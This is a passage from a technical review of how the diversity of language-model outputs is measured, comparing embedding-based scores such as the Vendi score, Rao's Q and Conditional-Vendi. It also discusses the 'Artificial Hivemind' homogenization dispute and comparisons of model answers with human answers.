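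Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested how much this matters in practice. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in the number of topics, in how evenly the sentences covered the topics, or in how many broader subject areas the topics came from, and checked whether 21 embedding-based measures ranked the sets correctly. The Vendi score had an average rank correlation of 0.77 with the true order, and the best measure, the graph-based Graph Entropy, reached 0.88. Average pairwise distance had done well on simulated data, but its correlation fell by about half on real text, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. Average cosine distance ranks samples of equal size exactly as Q and the order-2 Leinster-Cobbold number do when both use cosine similarity, so the advice applies to those too.

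This ranking of measures is not settled. With another embedding model, average distance detected the number and evenness of topics reasonably well. Sentences about different topics are also much easier to tell apart than fifty answers to the same prompt.

The Vendi score can fall when one pair of responses becomes less similar and nothing else changes. Diversity should rise in this case, and Leinster-Cobbold numbers never fall. Pasarkar and Dieng list this requirement among the axioms of diversity and write that the Vendi scores satisfy the same axioms as Hill numbers. But Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, constructed a counterexample, and *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) presents another. For a third example, suppose one response compares time to a river, another to a garden, and a third to a river running through a garden. The third has a similarity of 0.7 to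 each of the others. If the river and the garden have a similarity of 0.2, the order-1 Vendi score is 2.06. If their similarity drops to 0, the score falls to 1.93, because the third response, treated as a vector, is now almost exactly a mixture of the other two and adds hardly any new direction. That is a defensible view of diversity, but it means that a lower Vendi score doesn't always show that responses have grown more alike.

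### More responses, higher scores

The two formulas diverge further as the sample grows. Suppose that every pair of responses has a similarity of 0.8.

| Responses | Vendi, order 1 | Vendi, order 2 | Leinster-Cobbold, any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.22 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 2.38 | 1.48 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 4.09 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 6.55 | 1.56 | 1.25 |

The typical pair is equally similar in every row, yet the order-1 Vendi score rises from about 4.1 with 100 responses to 6.6 with 1,000. The eigenvalues explain the increase. One eigenvalue, 0.8 + 0.2/*n*, represents what all the responses have in common. The other *n* − 1 are each 0.2/*n* and represent what is specific to individual responses. These small eigenvalues always add up to about a fifth of the total, but a larger sample has more of them, and each is smaller. At order 1, they count much like a growing number of rare kinds,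 so the score increases by a factor of roughly 1.6 with every tenfold increase in *n*. At order 2, squaring makes them negligible. The Leinster-Cobbold number stays near 1.25 because the ordinariness of each response is about 0.8 at any sample size.

The slight rise at order 2 comes from pairing each response with itself, which matters most in small samples. Without these pairs, the Leinster-Cobbold number is 1/0.8 = 1.25 and the Vendi score is 1/0.64 = 1.56 at every sample size.

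One can defend the increase at order 1, since each new response does contain something new. Whether that is an idea or a turn of phrase depends on the similarity function. Either way, order-1 Vendi scores from samples of different sizes are not comparable. If 25 identical models each give 50 responses with these similarities, a single model scores 3.5 and the pool of 1,250 responses scores 6.9. Dividing the pooled score by the single-model score would suggest nearly two distinct models, although all 25 are identical. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) proves that, for independent samples from any distribution, the expected logarithm of the score increases with sample size.

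The usual precaution is to draw samples of equal size. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) followed groups of language models through 1,000 rounds of conversation and compared an early phase with the last third. For each phase, the study drew ten blocks of text 200 times and averaged the scores. The effective number fell from 7.16 to 6.96 out of 10, a small drop that unequal samples could easily have hidden or exaggerated.

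Estimating uncertainty by resampling can introduce the same error. The standard bootstrap draws with replacement, which creates exact duplicates and lowers the score. For this reason, *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a study of website designs and "vibe coding" (having AI write software from plain-language requests), draws subsamples without replacement.

### How large a sample is enough?

With cosine similarity, the order-1 score must level off as the sample grows. An embedding with 384 dimensions has only 384 independent directions, so the score can't exceed 384. Friedman and Dieng cite a theorem under which the error in the underlying entropy shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. In *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, Ospanov and Farnia (2024) proved that, for cosine similarity, a sample on the order of the number of dimensions is enough for the score to level off. On photographs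 with 768-dimensional embeddings, they found that the score had nearly settled by 5,000 images.

They also tested the Gaussian kernel, a similarity function that decays with the distance between two embeddings:

exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/(2*σ*²))

The bandwidth, *σ*, sets how quickly similarity decreases with distance. This function has no limit on the number of directions, and the order-1 score was still rising after 20,000 samples, both for photographs and for paragraphs that GPT-4 had written about 100 countries. Ospanov and Farnia propose keeping only the largest eigenvalues (for example, 10,000) and distributing the sum of the rest equally among them. This correction is unnecessary for the order-2 score because its estimate converges for every similarity function.

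An order-1 Vendi score computed from the usual 50 responses per cell, with embeddings of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, may describe those responses well, but it is a poor estimate of how varied the model's responses would be over thousands of requests.

Pasarkar and Dieng's advice on the order *q* predates these results and came from work on images and molecules. After comparing 40 image generators, they recommended orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and order infinity for detecting duplicates. They preferred 0.5 or 1 for noticing a rare class among varied common ones. Low orders register rare items but are the most sensitive to sample size. In the example where all similarities are 0.8, the order-0.5 score is 28 with 100 responses and 226 with 1,000. Order 2 is a better choice for a study with 50 responses per cell.

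The Vendi score is practical to compute for a few thousand responses, even directly from the *n* × *n* similarity matrix. Finding that matrix's eigenvalues takes time proportional to *n*³, so doubling the sample multiplies the time by eight, and researchers rarely use more than 20,000 samples. With cosine similarity and *d*-dimensional embeddings, a *d* × *d* matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues, and using it makes the time grow only in proportion to *n*.

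### The choice of similarity

The main attraction of the Vendi score is that it works without clusters. The researcher doesn't have to choose a cut-off or decide how many kinds there are, and can use any suitable similarity function, whether it compares meanings, styles or pieces of code. The similarity function still contains decisions about what counts as the same answer, though, and they are harder to see there.

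With a Gaussian kernel, for example, the bandwidth alone can determine the result. In a large sample of embeddings of length 1, where every pair has a cosine of 0.8, a bandwidth of 2 gives each pair a similarity of 0.95 and the sample a Leinster-Cobbold number of 1.05. The number rises to 1.74 at a bandwidth of 0.6 and to 148 at 0.2. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) encountered this problem with groups of five models, for which a Vendi score can range from 1 to 5. At the chosen bandwidth, scores based on the meaning of the models' answers fell between about 1.01 and 1.02 for the groups compared. The study therefore uses each score only to rank groups and never compares the levels of different scores.

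Cosine similarity has no bandwidth, but its scale is still arbitrary. Davey and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.657 between answers by different people. Taken literally, this means that a crowd of any size has an effective number of about 1.5 answers (1/0.657), compared with 1.2 for a single model answering repeatedly. It is plausible that the crowd's answers are more diverse than the model's, but 1.5 is far too low to be a believable count of the ideas in a large crowd.

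For 73 websites in *One Tool, One Taste?*, cosine similarities gave an order-2 Vendi score of 12.0. Sorting the same sites into six types of design, and treating each site that fitted none of them as its own type, gave an order-2 Hill number of 6.0. The Hill number treats all sites of one type as identical, while the Vendi score also reflects the differences among them. The Vendi score depends on which part of the page is compared, and it rose to 16.3 when the comparison used only the top of each page.

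Changing the embedding model can also change the score, so *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares systems only under the same embedding model. Repeating the analysis with several embedding models is a stronger check. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) did this with five, for research ideas generated by a small Qwen model, and its main conclusions held. Adding a second measure based on the same embeddings provides much weaker support. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) notes that agreement between its Vendi score and average cosine distance is expected because both come from the same similarity matrix.

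### Metric-space magnitude

A researcher can vary how quickly similarity fades with distance instead of fixing it. In *Metric Space Magnitude for Evaluating the Diversity of Latent Representations*, Limbeck, Andreeva and colleagues (2024) turn the distance *d* between two responses into a similarity exp(−*td*), which fades faster with distance when *t* is larger. They invert the matrix of these similarities and add up all the entries of the inverse. The sum, called the magnitude, is an effective number of points. It approaches 1 as *t* approaches 0 and all responses are treated as identical, and it approaches *n*, the number of responses, as *t* grows and they are treated as completely distinct.

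For two responses a distance *d* apart, the magnitude is 2/(1 + exp(−*td*)). If their similarity is 0.8 at *t* = 1, the magnitude is 1.11, the same as the Leinster-Cobbold number. It is 1.01 at *t* = 0.1 and 1.81 at *t* = 10. Limbeck and colleagues plot the magnitude against *t* and summarize the curve by the area under it, using an automatic rule to set the upper limit of *t*. The curve is like a diversity profile, but with resolution varying instead of *q*. Comparing the curves of two models shows whether their ranking depends on how finely one distinguishes their answers.

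However, magnitude has a serious limitation for studying homogenization, because adding an exact duplicate doesn't change it. Limbeck and colleagues count this as an advantage over the Vendi score. But it means that a model that gives one metaphor 98 times and another twice has the same magnitude as a model that gives each of them 50 times. This is reasonable for judging the range of a dataset, but a measure of homogenization needs to detect the first model's repetition.

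## Splitting embedding-based scores between prompts and models

A Vendi score for a whole table of responses combines variety from resampling, models and prompts, just as a pooled Hill number does. Researchers can still separate the three without going back to counting kinds, because some embedding-based scores can also be partitioned.

### Variance within and between models

Rao's Q is the easiest to split. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and dissimilarity is one minus the cosine. Q is then the variance of the embeddings, meaning their average squared distance from their mean. If we call the average embedding of a model's responses its centroid, then

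pooled Q = average Q within models + variance of the centroids

This holds because the gap between a response and the overall mean is the gap from the response to its model's centroid plus the gap from that centroid to the overall mean. When we square these gaps and average over all responses, the cross terms cancel. The equation is exact if every model contributes the same number of responses. Otherwise, each model needs a weight proportional to its number of responses.

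Schaeffer and colleagues report averages over their 12 metaphor topics of 0.191 within models and 0.341 for the pool. The difference, 0.150, is the between-model component and makes up 44% of the total. Two responses from the same model have an average cosine similarity of 0.805, and the averages imply about 0.65 for two responses from different models.

Sampling error explains very little of the 0.150. Centroids based on 50 responses would differ slightly even if all 15 models were identical, but this would add only about 0.004. With five responses per model, it would add almost 0.04. But the 0.150 includes differences in format and phrasing. For example, some Google models often offer several metaphors at once.

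The additive split has the weakness of Lande's partition, because Q cannot exceed 1. Converting to order-2 effective numbers avoids this.

| | Rao's Q | Effective number, 1/(1 − Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Within models | 0.191 | 1.24 |
| Pooled | 0.341 | 1.52 |
| Pooled divided by within | | 1.23 |

This conversion is only illustrative, since it starts from averages over topics. For single topics, the ratio runs from 1.18 for "the Internet" to 1.32 for "nature". The ratio is more useful for comparing topics or groups of models under one embedding model than for concluding that the 15 models amount to 1.23 models in any ordinary sense. Responses to the same prompt share a subject and a format, which keeps their cosines well above zero and the ratio low. If the average cosine between different models were 0.5 instead of 0.65, the ratio would still be only 1.55.

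The within-model figure of 1.24 is the harmonic mean of the models' order-2 Leinster-Cobbold numbers. Reeve and colleagues also use a harmonic mean at order 2 in their partition, which can take a similarity matrix at every order. At order 1, their alpha is a geometric mean.

A second application of the variance equation brings in the prompts:

pooled Q = Q within cells + variance between models within prompts + variance between prompts

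As with entropy, the last two parts can depend on whether the researcher pools models or prompts first.

### Renormalized centroids

The sum works only if the centroids are not rescaled to length 1. A researcher might rescale them because a centroid is shorter than the embeddings it averages, unless those embeddings are all identical.

Suppose one model always compares time to a river, while another compares it to a river or a thief with equal probability. If the two metaphors have zero similarity, we can represent them as (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the models' centroids are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). Q is 0 for the first model and 0.5 for the second, for an average of 0.25. The variance of the centroids is 0.125, and the two parts add up to the pooled Q of 0.375. Rescaling the second centroid to unit length, (0.71, 0.71), raises the between-model part to 0.146, and the sum to 0.396, which no longer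 matches the pooled Q.

The second centroid was short because that model's responses point in different directions. Rescaling it counts some of the variety within the model a second time, as a difference between models. Schaeffer and colleagues use rescaled centroids in their charts and get a between-model Q of 0.184. Adding the within-model 0.191 gives 0.375, well above the pooled 0.341. They acknowledge the mismatch and note that the rescaled figure measures how closely the models' average directions agree, however repetitive each model is. That can be worth knowing, but the figure is not a share of the pooled variety.

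### Effective rank

Effective rank measures roughly how many directions the responses vary in. The calculation subtracts the average embedding from every response, finds the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, divides them by their total, and takes the exponential of their Shannon entropy. Without the subtraction, this would be the order-1 Vendi score with cosine similarity.

Dividing by the total discards the amount of variation. Among the 12 topics, "time" had the lowest within-model Q but the second-highest within-model effective rank. The responses stayed close to the image of a river, but their small departures from it pointed in many directions. Using effective rank alone would therefore place one of the most repetitive topics among the most varied.

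Effective rank also has no simple partition. The pooled covariance matrix is the sum of a within-model and a between-model matrix, but the eigenvalues of a sum depend on how the two matrices' eigenvectors align. Suppose all the models vary along one shared direction and their centroids also differ along a single direction, so that effective rank is 1 both within and between models. If the two directions coincide, the pooled effective rank is 1. If they are at right angles, it is 2 when both account for equal variance and 1.38 when one accounts for 90% of the variance. No formula can therefore recover the pooled value from the within-model and between-model values alone. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, effective rank averaged 17.4 within models, 6.5 between centroids and 43.7 for the pool, which is neither the sum (23.9) nor the product (113).

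### Conditional-Vendi

The Vendi score can be partitioned if we subtract entropies instead of comparing centroids. Jalali and colleagues do this for prompts, using matrix formulas from Sanchez Giraldo, Rao and Principe (2012), in *Measures of Entropy from Data Using Infinitely Divisible Kernels*. (This is Murali Rao, not the statistician behind Rao's Q.)

1. Fill one *n* × *n* matrix with the similarities between the responses, and another with the similarities between the prompts that produced them. Both have ones on the diagonal.
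2. Multiply the two matrices entry by entry. Two items in the resulting joint matrix are similar only if both their prompts and their responses are similar.
3. Divide each of the three matrices by *n* and calculate the entropy of its eigenvalues. Call the results H(response), H(prompt) and H(response, prompt).

The two factors are then

Conditional-Vendi = exp[H(response, prompt) − H(prompt)]

Information-Vendi = exp[H(response) + H(prompt) − H(response, prompt)]

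Multiplying them cancels everything except H(response), so

Vendi = Conditional-Vendi × Information-Vendi

Conditional-Vendi measures the variety that remains when the prompt is known, and Information-Vendi measures the variety associated with the prompts. Both scores are at least 1.

Jalali and colleagues also define order-2 versions, Conditional-RKE and Information-RKE, where RKE (Rényi kernel entropy) is their name for the order-2 Vendi score. Conditional-RKE needs no eigenvalues:

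Conditional-RKE = (sum of squared entries of the prompt matrix) / (sum of squared entries of the joint matrix)

Researchers have proposed similar splits. *Vendi Information Gain* (2025) subtracts a conditional Vendi entropy from an unconditional one, as an alternative to mutual information. *Scendi Score* (2024) divides the covariance matrix of image embeddings into a part due to the text prompt and a part due to the model.

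### Unrelated prompts

Conditional-Vendi has a simple meaning when different prompts have zero similarity. Suppose there are *P* prompts with equal numbers of responses. The joint matrix then has one block of response similarities for each prompt and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are those of the separate prompts, each divided by *P*, which gives

H(response, prompt) = ln *P* + average entropy per prompt

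The prompt matrix has *P* equal eigenvalues, so H(prompt) is ln *P*. Subtracting it leaves the average entropy per prompt, and the exponential of an average entropy is a geometric mean:

Conditional-Vendi = geometric mean of the prompts' own Vendi scores

This is the counterpart of alpha at *q* = 1, with prompts as the plots. For example, suppose a model gives two responses to each of two prompts. The first pair has a similarity of 0.8 and a Vendi score of 1.38, and the second pair has a similarity of 0 and a Vendi score of 2. Conditional-Vendi is the geometric mean of the two scores, √(1.38 × 2), or 1.66. If responses to different prompts also have a similarity of 0, the Vendi score for all four responses is 3.33 and Information-Vendi is 2, the number of prompts.

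When some prompts have more responses than others, the order-1 score becomes a weighted geometric mean and still works. The order-2 formula squares the weights, as Jost's alpha does, which causes the same problem. Sanchez Giraldo and colleagues state that knowing a second variable can never raise the entropy of the first, at any order, which implies that Information-RKE is at least 1. The earlier example with a 90–10 split between models A and C is a counterexample, because Information-RKE is 0.96 if we treat the two models as two prompts. Collecting the same number of responses to each prompt prevents this when the prompts are unrelated.

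### Adding the model as a second condition

Jalali and colleagues condition only on the prompt, so if the responses come from several models, Conditional-Vendi combines the variety within each model with the differences between models. The same algebra can separate the two, because *Multivariate Extension of Matrix-based Rényi's α-order Entropy Functional* (Yu, Sánchez Giraldo and colleagues, 2018) defines joint entropies for three or more variables by multiplying additional matrices entry by entry. The three-way split below is derived from these definitions, but researchers have not tested it as a score.

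Add a third matrix, with a 1 where two responses come from the same model and a 0 elsewhere. The entropy that remains when both the prompt and the model are known is

H(response | prompt, model) = H(response, prompt, model) − H(prompt, model)

and the Vendi score splits into

- alpha = exp[H(response | prompt, model)]
- model beta = exp[H(response | prompt) − H(response | prompt, model)]
- prompt beta = Information-Vendi

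These multiply to the Vendi score of the whole table, just as the three factors for counted kinds multiply to gamma. Model beta cannot fall below 1, because conditioning on an additional variable never raises this kind of entropy. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) derives that rule from strong subadditivity, a theorem about entropy in quantum physics. If the models are equally represented, model beta also cannot exceed the number of models.

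If the prompts are unrelated and the samples are equal in size, model beta is the geometric mean of one ratio per prompt. Each ratio is the Vendi score of all the models' responses to that prompt, divided by the geometric mean of the single-model scores.

Suppose one model always answers "time is a river", another always answers "time is a stream", and the two answers have a similarity of 0.8. Each model has a Vendi score of 1 and the pool has a score of 1.38, so model beta is 1.38. Counting kinds would give a beta of 2 if the answers were classified as different kinds and 1 if they were classified as the same kind. The embedding version gives a value in between without requiring that classification, but the value depends on the similarity function.

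At order 1, sample size can badly inflate model beta because its numerator comes from a larger pool than its denominator. For the 25 identical models in the earlier example, model beta should be 1, but it would be 1.95 at order 1 and 1.01 at order 2. A researcher who prefers order 1 can compare the result with a shuffled baseline, which in this example would also be about 1.95.

### Prompts that resemble each other

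Treating all prompts as unrelated requires several responses to each one. If every prompt occurs only once, each block holds a single response, and Conditional-Vendi is 1 whatever the model produces. The approach therefore doesn't work for many real datasets, such as logs of user requests or images generated from a long list of captions.

Jalali and colleagues avoid this problem with a soft prompt kernel, a function that rates the similarity of two prompts between 0 and 1. Responses to "an animal is drinking from a river" and "an animal is resting under a tree" can then count partly as responses to the same request. They prove that if the prompts form tight, well-separated groups, the truncated version of their score, which keeps only the largest eigenvalues, is close to the geometric mean of the groups' Vendi scores, weighted by group size. This lets them compare responses to a type of prompt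 instead of a single prompt, without using a clustering algorithm to find the types.

The drawback is that differences between similar prompts can pass for variety in the model. The earlier example of two models with swapped answers (*a* then *b*, and *b* then *a*) shows how far this can go. Alpha should be 1 and model beta 2. If *a* and *b* have zero similarity, the three-way formula gives these results for different similarities between the two prompts:

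| Similarity of the prompts | Alpha | Model beta |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.44 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |

The responses are the same in every row, but as the prompts become more similar, the calculation attributes less variety to the models and more to alpha, until each model looks varied and the two look identical to each other. This is a mistake if the prompts ask about different things, because a model's answers then differ only because the questions do. But if the prompts are paraphrases, a model that answers them differently arguably does have variety of its own.

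With a soft kernel, then, a model beta of 1 does not prove that the models respond alike to each prompt. Bach (2022) finds a more general limitation of this kind in *Information Theory with Kernel Methods*. With suitable similarity functions, these entropies can fully characterize whether two variables are independent, but only partially characterize whether they are independent given a third.

Conditional-Vendi also depends on the bandwidth of the prompt kernel. With a very small bandwidth, all prompts count as unrelated and the score describes single prompts, while a very large one makes all prompts count as the same and gives the ordinary Vendi score. Jalali and colleagues, who mistakenly reverse these two cases in an appendix remark, chose the smallest bandwidth that kept the variance of the score below 0.01 over repeated evaluations. For text, this gave bandwidths between 0.1 and 0.8.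 Their method makes the score stable, but it doesn't ensure that a person would consider the prompts it treats as similar to be interchangeable.

For an experiment with 50 responses per cell, treating different prompts as unrelated makes the results easier to interpret. A soft kernel makes them more ambiguous, but it is worth using when the prompts don't repeat.

### Tests with known answers

Jalali and colleagues tested whether Conditional-Vendi responds to the right source of variety. In the clearest experiment, they used Stable Diffusion XL to make pictures of ten types of animal. Some prompts mentioned only "an animal", while others named the species. They then simulated ten generators by restricting the pictures to one type, two types and so on, up to ten.

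The ordinary Vendi score rose with the number of types in both cases. Conditional-Vendi rose quickly when the prompts left the species open, but only slightly when they named it. This is the desired result, because in the second case most of the variety came from the person writing the prompts. The pattern recurred with fruits and with a second image generator. It also matched scores the researchers calculated within known groups of prompts.

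A simulation with 1,000 pairs of points, which stood for prompts and outputs, tested both factors.

| Change in the simulation | Conditional-Vendi | Information-Vendi |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt clusters increase from 1 to 4, output clusters fixed | 2.21 → 1.34 | 2.97 → 4.61 |
| Output clusters increase from 2 to 6, prompt clusters fixed at 2 | 1.55 → 2.46 | 4.01 → 3.42 |

In the first row, the prompts account for more and more of the variety in the outputs. In the second row, each group of prompts leads to a wider range of outputs. Both factors change as expected. In another test, the researchers replaced a growing share of generated images with random ones, and Information-Vendi fell as the link between prompt and image weakened.

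The evidence from language models is weaker. The researchers generated 20,000 short stories with Llama 2 at each of four temperatures, covering ten genres with 20 subjects and themes each. Conditional-Vendi rose from 45.4 at a temperature of 0.4 to 49.6 at 1.3. It also rose for Gemma 3 (40.8 to 48.2) and Phi-4 Mini (41.0 to 51.6). But higher temperatures should raise almost any diversity score, including one that ignores prompts, so this test does not show that the score removed the prompts' contribution. The test also can't distinguish more inventive stories from less coherent ones.

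None of these experiments tests the three-way split. The ten simulated generators were subsets of one model's pictures, and the researchers scored each subset separately. A direct test would need several models with known overlaps in their answers to the same prompts.

### How many responses the split needs

Conditional-Vendi needs even larger samples than the Vendi score. Multiplying the two similarity matrices is equivalent to combining every dimension of the response embeddings with every dimension of the prompt embeddings, which gives 262,144 combinations when each has 512 dimensions. Jalali and colleagues prove an error bound for the logarithm of the score that grows with the square root of this number and shrinks roughly as 1/√*n*. On a standard set of captioned photographs, the score had not stabilized at 25,000 samples, the most they could process.

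They therefore apply Ospanov and Farnia's truncation to both the joint matrix and the prompt matrix. If *t* is the number of eigenvalues kept, the error bound for the truncated score depends on √(*t*/*n*) and not on the number of dimensions. With *t* at 10,000, the score settled before 15,000 samples. Conditional-RKE also settled before 15,000 samples, without truncation, and its error shrinks as 1/√*n* whatever the number of dimensions. Computing Conditional-RKE takes time proportional to *n*², compared with *n*²*t* for the truncated score and *n*³ for the full one.

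The problem is smaller when the prompts are unrelated, because the prompt matrix then has only as many dimensions as there are prompts. The error bound then depends mainly on the number of responses per prompt relative to the dimensions of the response embeddings. But 50 responses from one model are few for an embedding with hundreds of dimensions. Truncating at 10,000 eigenvalues doesn't help a study with 9,000 responses, because its matrices have at most 9,000. At that size, Conditional-RKE with equal numbers of responses in every cell is the safer choice.

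## What measurements of homogenization have found

Much of the recent argument about homogenization concerns a single paper, *Artificial Hivemind*. Other researchers have replicated its similarity scores, but there is a dispute about what the scores mean.

### The hivemind claim

Jiang and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. They kept short, harmless messages in English and had GPT-4o select those with many acceptable answers, such as a request for a blurb introducing an invented religion. This left 26,000 queries, of which the main experiments used 100.

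Jiang and colleagues found that individual models often give similar responses to the same prompt. For 79% of the combinations of model and prompt, the model's 50 responses had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. When they used min-p sampling, which is intended to produce more varied text, 61.2% of response pairs still scored above 0.8. They concluded that lasting solutions require changes in training.

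Their best-known example of similarity between models is a request for a metaphor about time. They plotted 1,250 responses from 25 models in two dimensions and saw just two main clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver. They also found the 50 most similar responses to each prompt and counted the models that had written them. If each model gave distinct answers, they reasoned, all 50 would come from one model. On average, the 50 came from about 8 models, and for some prompts from more than 10.

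Jiang and colleagues also suggest that training might contribute to homogenization by pushing a model towards one of several equally good answers. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and compared them with the scores of reward models, which grade responses during training. The scores matched the ratings less closely among responses that people rated about equally good. This is weak evidence, because almost any correlation shrinks when the responses vary less in quality.

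### One river and a long tail

Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined the metaphor example with two sets of responses. They collected 750 from their own 15 models, most of them newer, and Jiang and colleagues gave them another 2,150 from 43 open-weight models. They then used Claude Fable 5, an AI model from Anthropic, to record everything each response compared time to.

| | 15 mostly newer models | 43 models from the original project |
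|---|---|---|
| Responses that mention a river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Responses that mention the next most common image | 18.4% (sculptor) | 4.5% (thief) |
| Responses that mention a weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |
| Effective number of images, order 1 | 6.23 | 7.11 |
| River's share of responses with only one image | 85.1% | 92.0% |

Both sets have one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, rather than two main clusters. Weaving is not among the two most common metaphors in either set.

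The effective numbers of 6 and 7 look high for such repetitive answers because they include every image in every response, so long lists inflate them. Of the 750 newer responses, 132 offered several metaphors to choose from. Among the 617 that used one metaphor, the effective number is 1.86, and the published shares imply a 73% chance that two random responses use the same image. In the older set, one model that brainstormed long lists supplied more than a third of all the images. Excluding that model lowers the effective number from 7.11 to 2.05.

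A response that offers a menu of options gives the reader some choice, but the usual table of models and prompts doesn't record variety within a single response. A user who wants one metaphor will nearly always get the river. When the 15 models give a single answer to this prompt, they count as at most 1.86 distinct models.

Schaeffer and colleagues are right that the two-cluster description is wrong, but two equal clusters would have been more diverse than the distribution they found. They don't dispute the concentration. They argue that the shape of the distribution matters for the remedy, since rare metaphors that already appear by default might be easy to bring out with a better prompt. That is plausible, but most of the tail of rare metaphors in their data comes from five models that tend to offer menus of options, and they did not test whether each model's own distribution has a tail.

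The labels are better evidence here than clusters of embeddings. On the newer responses, three types of clustering algorithm found from 4 to 52 clusters per topic. On same-sized samples of the older responses, two of the three found between one and three clusters, so someone relying on those algorithms could easily have reported two. One weakness of the labels is that the second reader who checked them was also an AI model. It agreed about the main image in 100 out of 100 newer responses and 96 out of 100 older ones.

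The example was also a favorable one for the hivemind claim, since "time" was among the least varied of the 12 topics.

### Similar compared with what?

Jiang and colleagues used a baseline of 0.1 to 0.2, the similarity between responses to unrelated prompts. A similarity of 0.8 sounds high next to it because such responses, for example a blurb for a religion and an answer about doubling the oxygen in the air, share no topic, vocabulary or format. Any two sensible responses to the same prompt, whether from people or from models, would be far more similar.

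Schaeffer and colleagues therefore built a harder baseline from pairs of responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. They found these pairs in the original project's data in two ways.

| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, by clustering (50 prompts) | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, by AI labels (15 prompts) | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |
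| Same prompt, original study with min-p sampling | not given | 81% | 61.2% |

Much of the similarity that looked like convergence therefore comes from the responses answering the same question. Some effect remains, since the original study's pairs score above 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

This residual shows that models sometimes repeat an idea, but not that they do so more than people would. The harder baseline describes a pool in which no two responses share an idea, and no real group of people would meet that standard, because some of them would also say that time is a river. The baseline may also be too high, because it uses text written by models, which may share habits of phrasing that people don't have. Those habits would raise the similarity even of responses with different ideas.

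The count of 8 models among the 50 most similar responses has no proper baseline either, though Schaeffer and colleagues work out a rough one. If it made no difference which model wrote a response, the 50 would be like a random draw from all 1,250. Such a draw has about a 12.5% chance of missing any given model, so it would include about 21.9 of the 25 models on average (25 × 0.875). The observed 8 is closer to 1, the value for completely distinct models, than to 21.9.

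Even with a better baseline, this count would mix up alpha and beta. Suppose all 25 models always compare time to a river, but one of them uses almost exactly the same words every time. Its 50 near-copies would fill the list, and the count would be 1, the same as if the models had nothing in common.

The most important evidence missing from this dispute is a set of human answers to the same prompts. The metaphor "time is a river" goes back at least to Heraclitus, so models that favor it may be reflecting what people say. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts but left them out because they suspected that most came from AI.

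Jiang and colleagues have shown that current models are repetitive, but not that models are more alike than people or that only training can help. The newer models gave nearly the same result, with an average same-model similarity of 0.805. Schaeffer and colleagues have shown that the original baseline was too easy to beat. They have not shown that models are diverse, and they explicitly leave open whether the hivemind is real. Jiang and colleagues posted a revised paper in October 2026, and its abstract still reports a "pronounced" hivemind effect and does not mention the critique.

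### Comparisons with people

Davey and colleagues do have human answers, because their prompts come from OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written by volunteers. People and models answered the same prompts, so any similarity the prompt creates affects both.

Answers from different models were more alike (0.750) than answers from different people (0.657). This was true in 12 of the 13 languages and for 245 of the 253 pairs of models. The other eight pairs all included one of two very small models whose output often broke down outside English. In Basque, the human answers were more alike.

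This is better evidence for a hivemind than the original study offered, but the comparison between different models needs more checking. The models' responses were about four times as long as the human ones (2,337 characters versus 585), and length can affect similarity scores. Davey and colleagues tested for this by cutting every text to 500 characters. They also tried two other embedding models and a measure based on shared strings of four characters. The gap between models and people remained in every test, but the tests covered only repeated responses from the same model. The difference of 0.093 between pairs of models and pairs of people was measured with only one embedding model, on texts of very different lengths.

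Davey and colleagues also found that the same-model gap tends to be larger in languages that a model translates into well. It averaged 0.270 in Russian and 0.076 in Basque. They interpret this as a tradeoff between performance and diversity, but part of the pattern could arise because models produce more broken text in languages they handle badly.

Neither study can show how varied one person's answers would be. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) measures something close to this in language use, including variation in text length and vocabulary. It finds more variation within individual speakers than within individual models, and more between speakers than between models. This suggests a loss of both alpha and beta diversity in style, though a person can vary their style without having new ideas.

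*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models for single words and compared the answers by exact match rather than with embeddings. Each model was given 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each, though a few models answered only some of them. Oak made up 95% of the trees, hammer 95% of the tools and rose 92% of the flowers. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total.

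Because 95% of the answers to the tree prompt were oaks, their pooled Hill number of order 2 is at most about 1.1, so the 105 models count as at most about 1.1 distinct models when naming a tree. The unrestricted prompt "Pick a word" drew 122 different words, but 46% of the answers were "serendipity". The Hill number of these answers is 122 at order 0, about 4.5 at order 2 and 2.2 at order infinity.

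Parikh compared the models' answers with norms that record what people say when asked to name members of a category. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that both covered. The models also tended to leave out the answers that people give second, such as orange for a fruit and tomato for a vegetable.

The one-word format doesn't seem to explain the result. When Parikh removed the length limit, oak still came first in 95% of replies. The main exceptions were categories whose answers are names. When asked for a painter, the models mostly answered Picasso in one word but Vincent van Gogh in longer replies. Models also don't simply choose the most common word. "Potato" is more frequent in ordinary text than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers.

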